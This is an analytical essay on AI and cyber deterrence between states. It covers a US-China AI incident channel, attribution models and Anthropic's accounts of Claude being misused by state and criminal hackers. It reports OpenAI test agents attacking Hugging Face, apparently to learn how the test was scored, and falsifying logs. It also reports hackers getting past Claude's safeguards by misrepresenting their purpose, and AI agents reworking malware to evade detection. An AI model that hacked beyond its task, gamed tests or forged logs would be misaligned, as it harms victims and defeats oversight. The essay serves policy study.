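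A low threshold for notification would produce many notices about trivial events, and officials might stop reading them carefully. With a high threshold, the victim could find the intrusion before being notified and draw its own conclusions. One compromise would be to base the threshold on the target, so that any intrusion into a power grid, hospital or government network requires a notice, however little damage it does.

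Nobody outside the governments knows who will answer the messages either. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about staffing or what happens after an alert. Triolo told VOA, the American broadcaster, that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, and that each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a rule, Washington could warn Beijing only about incidents that an American company chose to report.

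### What a notice would have to say

Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how hard it would be to write such a notice. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs and visiting websites.

From July 11 to 13, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's technical report says the company identified its own agents as the likely culprits on July 20. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government portal for health data.

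Nobody seriously suspected the American government of attacking Hugging Face or spying on its Australian ally. But if the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's network, Chinese investigators would have traced the intrusion to computers run by a large American company with military customers. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

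A bare denial would help very little. Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. It expects the United States to call the attack an accident in 90% of cases when it was one, and in 60% of cases when it wasn't. After a denial, the chance of a deliberate attack falls only to

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 22%

If the notice includes records that a guilty government could produce only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a notice has to contain evidence that is hard to fake.

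| What the notice should say | How the other government could check it |
|---|---|
| Which model acted, when and from which internet addresses | Compare this with the victim's own records |
| What task the agents had and who gave it to them | Have outside investigators read the original instructions |
| Whether any government agency ordered or paid for the work | Hardly at all, since secret orders leave few traces |
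| What the agents copied and who has seen it | Partly, from the victim's records of outgoing data |
| Whether the agents are still running | See whether the intrusion stops |

The agents' task is probably the most persuasive item in the notice. OpenAI could show that the agents were taking a test and that they targeted Hugging Face because of it. The intrusion into the health portal would be harder to explain, because intelligence services also want health records. The notice would have to make clear what the agent was looking for there and whether any official had received the data.

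Even good records can be unreliable. Reuters, as cited by VOA, reported that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. A foreign government would want copies of the logs that the agents could not have altered, or the findings of an independent investigator. METR, which investigated the attack independently, published its findings on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack, which would be far too late in a crisis.

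An early notice is also more believable, because a state that had ordered a secret attack would be unlikely to announce it before the victim noticed. OpenAI couldn't have sent a notice that early, because it traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it. Governments can't pass on this information until companies find it, so better monitoring inside the companies might speed up notices more than a faster link between capitals would.

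The governments would also have to decide how much to reveal. China could learn from a detailed notice how an American model gets past its safeguards, and which flaws in Chinese computers it used. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem with inspections. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect such information.

### Useful or only symbolic

The article in War on the Rocks defends the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they don't limit anyone's AI or include verification. They can still help two rivals that both want to avoid an accidental war, and they can give early warning if one side stops behaving as expected. The article mentions a false AI-written intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China during the fighting with Iran. A quick question to the other side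 might expose such a mistake.

One can easily argue that these measures are symbolic. The September announcement gave two leaders something to celebrate and required no concessions from either. China has cut off military contacts when angry and could do the same with this channel. The 2024 Geneva talks did not become a regular dialogue. War on the Rocks concedes that governments can easily abandon such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing data about its armed forces under a European agreement. It also warns that negotiating them can become an end in itself.

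The sceptics are right about the AI channel for now, because an agreement to talk about incidents is of little use when nobody has defined an incident. But their argument does not hold for confidence-building measures in general. The 1963 hotline had no enforcement either, and it helped in 1967 because trained people staffed each end and neither government wanted a war. The AI channel would become more like the hotline if the two governments named its staff, required companies to report incidents and regularly practised sending notices.

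Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, suggests that relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit. If so, a working channel would still be worth having, though it would not stop either country from using AI in a war it had chosen to fight.

### Norms among people who don't know one another

Governments deal with one another for decades and know where to send a complaint, so a state that breaks a norm risks its reputation and retaliation in kind. An anonymous hacker risks neither, because he can come back under another name.

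A norm between states can survive a violation if the other states condemn it. This works less well with millions of individuals, because someone will nearly always break the norm, and the damage may be done before anyone knows whom to condemn.

Norms restrain individuals who belong to a community. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and allows time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing the flaw. Researchers want jobs and the respect of their colleagues, so they have reputations to protect. Some criminals also have reputations to protect, because a ransomware gang needs its victims to believe that it will unlock their files once they pay. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, several gangs promised to leave hospitals alone. Other gangs kept attacking hospitals, and nobody could hold them to the promise.

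Hotlines between governments have no real equivalent for individuals. A government can't call an unknown hacker to ask whether he meant to disable a hospital. It can call the company whose model he used, or the government of the country where his computer seems to be, but this depends on an identifiable company or official with reasons to answer truthfully.

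## Cyber operations, where states and individuals use the same AI

A government has to find out who carried out a cyberattack before it can complain or retaliate. The attacker may be a state, a criminal, or a criminal working with a state. In 2014, hackers stole data from about 500 million Yahoo accounts. Three years later, American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two criminals they said had worked for the officers.

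One of the criminals, Alexsey Belan, was on the FBI's list of most wanted hackers. The prosecutors said the officers had protected him instead of arresting him, and that he had used his access to Yahoo to make money for himself. The other, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada and went to prison. A threat of sanctions might have influenced the Russian government, but Baratov had more reason to fear arrest in Canada.

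### How investigators find the attacker

Investigators usually start with technical traces, such as the attacker's code and the internet addresses the attack came through. These traces can be misleading, because a hacker can route an attack through computers in several countries. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), writes that finding the right computer doesn't reveal who gave the order. Intelligence services may be able to learn this from spies or intercepted messages. The government then has to decide whether to accuse anyone publicly and how much evidence to show.

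The FBI blamed North Korea less than four weeks after hackers disabled computers at Sony Pictures in 2014. It gave few details, and many technical experts were sceptical. Their doubts faded after the press reported that American spies had been inside North Korean networks, but the same reports alerted North Korea to the spying.

Other public accusations have taken longer. The United States took seven months to blame North Korea for WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. It took nearly eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017. Western governments took 11 weeks to accuse Russia of disabling satellite modems at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A government may know who was responsible well before it says so publicly, since it may want its allies to join the accusation.

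Early guesses about who carried out an attack can also be wrong. When hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but in 2015 American prosecutors charged a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Even so, Nye thinks imperfect attribution can deter some attacks, because an attacker never knows how much the victim can prove.

### When the victim has several suspects

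Attribution becomes more complicated when several actors could have carried out the same attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets a chance to attack at a time. The defender then sees a signal, which represents everything it knows about whether there was an attack and who was responsible. It gains by retaliating against the guilty party but loses by hitting an innocent one, so it retaliates only if it is sure enough who attacked.

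The defender can make three mistakes:

- **A false alarm:** in 2018 the Democratic Party told the FBI that Russians seemed to be trying to break into its voter database. The intruders were testers hired by the party's own branch in Michigan.
- **A missed attack:** Iran blamed faulty parts and poor engineering while the Stuxnet worm was damaging its centrifuges.
- **The wrong suspect:** in 1998 the Pentagon attributed break-ins at its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

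Each potential attacker weighs its gain against the extra chance of retaliation that an attack brings, as in the earlier formula for deterrence. But here that chance depends on what the other suspects are doing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the traces of an attack on a power grid point to state A. Such traces appear in 80% of A's attacks, but also in 20% of attacks by state B, which sometimes copies A's methods. If A and B are equally likely to attack, the victim can be 80% sure that A is guilty. It retaliates whenever it is at least 75% sure, so it retaliates against A. If B becomes three times as likely to attack as A, the same traces make the victim only

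0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 3 × 0.2) = 57%

sure. It no longer retaliates, and A can attack without fear of punishment, although A itself hasn't changed.

Baliga and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model: when one suspect becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and some may attack more. Their proof covers existing suspects, but adding a new one can have the same effect. If a criminal gang joins A and B in the example, attacks as often as they do, and leaves A's traces in 20% of its attacks, the victim's confidence in A's guilt falls from 80% to 67%.

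If AI lets many more people carry out cyberattacks that look like a state's, poor control over individuals would weaken deterrence between governments. Hackers who don't fear retaliation would attack anyway, and a state could hide its own attacks among theirs.

#### How better detection can backfire

Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the extra ones are hard to attribute. In a hypothetical example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran has two potential attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, while half of the Saudi attacks it detects look Israeli and the other half are clearly Saudi. Israel uses 80% of its chances to attack and Saudi Arabia 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is therefore Israeli 76% of the time, which is just enough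 for Iran to retaliate.

Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look like Saudi attacks. It can no longer trust signs that point to Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating for attacks that look Saudi. Saudi Arabia no longer faces retaliation and attacks whenever it can. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so Iran is now only 62% confident that an attack that looks Israeli came from Israel, and it stops retaliating against Israel too. Israel then also attacks whenever it can, even though Iran now detects every Israeli attack.

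Looking for more evidence can also make an attack more likely even when there is only one suspect. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only a quarter of North Korea's attacks. When they don't find it, they are less sure that North Korea attacked and less willing to retaliate. With the paper's numbers, this raises the chance that North Korea attacks from 25% to 33%.

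In the model, some improvements always help, including fewer false alarms and better detection of attacks whose source is clear. A government can also deter more attacks by committing in advance to retaliate when the evidence is good, but it may do better to retaliate less when the evidence is ambiguous. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by the same three authors, warns that focusing only on China and Russia would tempt other adversaries to be more aggressive.

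The model's numbers are invented, and its results depend on attackers knowing how well the victim can identify them. A government that improved its detection in secret could only gain. But the model fits some real behaviour. According to American officials, Russian hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, since North Korea was already an obvious suspect. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* also gives uncertainty about who was responsible as the reason the United States didn't retaliate for Titan Rain, a series of thefts from its military networks in the early 2000s.

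### Four ways to discourage an attack

Nye describes four means of discouraging cyberattacks: retaliation, denial, entanglement (in which an attack would also hurt the attacker) and norms.

| | Does the victim need to know who attacked? | Effect on states | Effect on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Punishment** | Yes | Can deter major attacks | Can deter criminals who fear arrest |
| **Denial** | No | Weak against the best intelligence services | Strong against most criminals |
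| **Entanglement** | No | Strong for China, weak for North Korea | Some criminals lose out if they ruin their victims |
| **Norms** | To some extent | Mainly major states | Some, through cooperation between police forces |

Nye's example of an individual who was punished is Ross Ulbricht, who ran Silk Road, an online market for illegal drugs. Ulbricht hid his identity with software, but the police found him, and in 2015 a court sentenced him to life in prison. Nye thinks such dramatic examples can deter others. However, new drug markets soon replaced Silk Road, and President Trump pardoned Ulbricht in 2025.

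Attacks on Ukraine's power grid show that denial can stop an attack even when it doesn't deter one. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. In April 2022 Ukrainian officials and the security company ESET said they had stopped another attack before it caused a blackout. Earlier improvements in defence evidently hadn't discouraged the hackers from trying.

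Nye illustrates entanglement with an example from finance. In 2009 the Chinese army wanted its government to retaliate for American arms sales to Taiwan by selling part of China's huge dollar reserves. The central bank objected that the sale would lose China a lot of money, and the government sided with the bank. A Chinese attack on the American power grid would similarly hurt China, because it would damage an economy that buys Chinese goods.

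As an example of restraint through norms, Nye cites former American officials who said the laws of war may have helped dissuade the United States from using cyberweapons against air defences in Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011. Planners couldn't predict what else the weapons would damage. They also couldn't be sure the weapons would work, so the laws of war were probably not the only reason.

### Rules for states and laws for individuals

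Governments have written one set of rules for their own conduct in cyberspace and another for criminals.

| | UN norms (2015) | Budapest Convention (2001) | UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it is meant to restrain** | States | Individuals, through national laws | Individuals, through national laws |
| **Legal force** | Voluntary | Binding on about 80 members | Binding on its members after 40 states ratify it |
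| **What it asks of states** | Not to damage other countries' critical infrastructure; not to knowingly let hackers operate from their territory | To make hacking a crime and share electronic evidence | Much the same, and to share evidence of other serious crimes |
| **Main weakness** | Nobody has authority to decide who broke them | Russia and China have not joined | Governments could use it to pursue their critics abroad |

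Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on the 11 UN norms in July 2015. The General Assembly later called on all members to follow them. Several norms protect particular targets, such as power stations and the teams that respond to computer emergencies, but none bans a type of program. Nye points out that such a ban, like other limits on software, would be almost impossible to verify.

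The norms have a poor record. The blackout in Ukraine came five months after the experts agreed on them, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with causing it. Russia denies responsibility. The United States has also accused Chinese hackers of hiding in American power and water networks so that they could disrupt service in a war, which China denies. The norm against damaging such networks doesn't clearly forbid breaking into them and waiting.

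Still, governments have kept the norms and continued to discuss them. In July 2025 they agreed to replace their temporary talks at the UN with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which was to begin work in 2026. It decides by consensus, so an accused government can block any finding against itself.

The two conventions on cybercrime give police in different countries a way to work together. If a hacker in Canada robs a French bank, French police can ask Canadian police to preserve his data before he deletes it. This fails if he lives in a country that won't cooperate. Russia proposed the newer convention and could join it, but joining wouldn't require Russia to extradite its own citizens.

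### Charging a state's hackers with crimes

Governments sometimes use criminal law to pressure another state. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets from American companies. China responded by boycotting the two governments' committee on cyber issues.

In the summer of 2015 the United States also signaled that it might impose sanctions. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. Until then, China had refused to distinguish commercial spying from other kinds.

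Nye thinks the indictments and the threat of sanctions changed what China said and perhaps what it did. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, so the effect may have been temporary.

None of the five officers has stood trial. An officer who stays in China has little to fear from an American court, but he risks arrest if he travels abroad. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man, after he landed in Milan. American prosecutors accuse him of hacking for a Chinese intelligence service. His lawyer said the police had the wrong man.

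Sanctions on named people are a similar mixture. They freeze an officer's foreign assets and forbid companies to deal with him, and a government can impose them without proving its case at trial. An indictment is mainly a step towards prison for a criminal, but for a state officer it is mainly a public accusation against his government, backed by more detailed evidence than a press release usually contains.

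### An AI company accuses China

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic made such an accusation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It had detected the operation in mid-September, and it says with "high confidence" that the hackers, whom it calls GTG-1002, were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Anthropic's Claude Code programming tool against about 30 targets around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

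Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. They got past the model's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. Claude sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as secret, so the attackers couldn't rely on everything it reported.

Jacob Klein, who leads the company's investigations, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the operation would have needed a team of about ten people without Claude. But people had to build the system that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and they checked Claude's results before it went on to the next stage.

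Klein based the accusation against China partly on similarities with earlier Chinese operations and on the choice of targets. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

Outside experts had doubts. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the company had published nothing that others could use to detect the attack or check the company's account. Klein replied that it had shared such evidence privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for reporting the attack, but said it was unclear which tasks AI had sped up. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model instead of a Chinese one, and suggested that they wanted Washington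 to notice.

China's foreign ministry said the accusation lacked evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. The office hours are weak evidence by themselves, since an impostor could keep them too. The undisclosed evidence may be much stronger, but only those who have seen it can judge.

### What closing the accounts achieved

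Anthropic investigated for ten days. It closed the hackers' accounts as it found them, warned the organisations affected and worked with the authorities. Anthropic normally closes accounts to stop misuse by individuals, but here it used the measure against an alleged state operation.

The ban stopped these hackers from using those accounts, and the warnings gave victims a chance to repair their systems. Neither step required knowing that China was responsible, because Anthropic would have banned a criminal gang for the same behaviour. That makes a ban much faster than most retaliation between states. Banning accounts resembles "persistent engagement", an American military doctrine of constantly disrupting hackers' operations, which The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* describes as a way of raising their costs.

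But closing an account can't bring back stolen data, and it didn't punish anyone. The hackers could open another account or move to an open-weight model. If the Chinese government was responsible, it lost a few accounts and some preparatory work, and faced some embarrassment, which seems too little to deter a second attempt.

The ban also couldn't stop the method from spreading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says every class of attacker the company had investigated now worked in a similar way. Free software reproduces much of the system that GTG-1002 had to build.

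### States, criminals and students in 2026

The 2026 report covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Its most extensive hacking case is an operation against more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian government bodies and drone companies. Anthropic links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. When security software recognised the hackers' malware, their AI agents altered it until it escaped detection.

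Criminals were using the same family of models. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransom, broke into a software supplier. In about 34 hours they took more than 2,100 digital keys belonging to over 40 companies, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also describes a lone activist who attacked European political parties. In another operation, involving two Chinese undergraduates, AI found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown software flaws in a month. A year earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had already described a man with only basic programming skills who was selling ransomware written by AI.

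Governments also use commercial AI to surveil their own populations. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a single consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects mobile phone data and compiles files on people. A large intelligence service could have built something similar without Claude, but a poorer government may gain as much from the model as a criminal does.

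In these cases, a Russian espionage group and ordinary criminals used Claude during the same months, and Anthropic closed accounts in response to both. The cases can't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude and chose the most notable examples.

### Whether AI makes attribution harder

Investigators used to treat an attack's sophistication as a clue that a state was behind it, because usually only a state could afford a large team of expert hackers. Anthropic says this clue is no longer reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that states carry out 10 of every 100 attacks and criminals carry out the other 90. If 80% of the states' attacks are sophisticated but only 1% of the criminals' are, a sophisticated attack comes from a state about 90% of the time. If AI makes 30% of the criminals' attacks sophisticated, this falls to about 23%.

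AI can weaken other clues too. Investigators may recognise a group by its programs or by the style of its code, but an AI agent can rewrite a program in minutes or imitate someone else's style. Sometimes no person will have ordered the attack, as with OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. A government could then blame another state for something that began as a company's test. The new channel for AI incidents between the United States and China is partly meant for such cases.

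A hacker who uses a commercial AI model leaves a record with its developer that can show his instructions, targets and working hours. Before AI, the victim's investigators rarely saw an attack from the hacker's side. Anthropic also used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the GTG-1002 case, so AI can speed up investigations too.

But nobody keeps such a record when a hacker runs an open-weight model on his own computer. A record can also point to the wrong party. In one of the 2026 cases, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Those attacks would at first have seemed to come from the company.

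The example of the North Korean code also suggests that if governments come to expect a developer's records as proof, they may hesitate to retaliate without them, and capable states will take care not to leave any. AI has probably made careless hackers easier to identify and careful ones harder to identify, which is bad for deterrence between states because the best intelligence services are among the most careful.

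### When a state is responsible for its hackers

Even if investigators identify the hacker, the victim may not be able to hold a state responsible. Under the main rules, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for what its own officers do and for what private hackers do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States wasn't responsible for abuses by rebels it had financed, trained and supplied in Nicaragua, because it hadn't had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By this high standard, a government that gave a ransomware gang money and access to an AI model might not be responsible for the gang's attacks. Anthropic's phrase "state-sponsored" could cover officers, contractors or criminals whom officials merely help, although the legal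 consequences would differ between them.

A state can also protect hackers without helping them. In May 2021 a ransomware gang called DarkSide caused the shutdown of the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that the government had some responsibility because the hackers were in Russia. The UN norm that states should not knowingly let hackers use their territory fits this case, though governments disagree about whether international law also requires states to follow it.

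Diplomatic pressure seemed to have some effect. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another gang, REvil, and said the United States had asked it to. Cooperation ended soon after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. For a while, the United States had been able to reach criminals in Russia by pressing their government, but this depended on that government seeing some benefit in arresting them.

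AI agents will make it harder to establish whether a state is responsible for a cyberattack. If an intelligence officer's AI agent breaks into a hospital that the officer never chose as a target, the state is probably still responsible, because states are responsible for their officers' actions even when the officers exceed their orders. A state is responsible for a hired gang's actions only if it ordered or controlled them. A government that gives a gang vague orders and lets the gang's AI choose the targets may be able to claim that it neither ordered nor controlled the attack.
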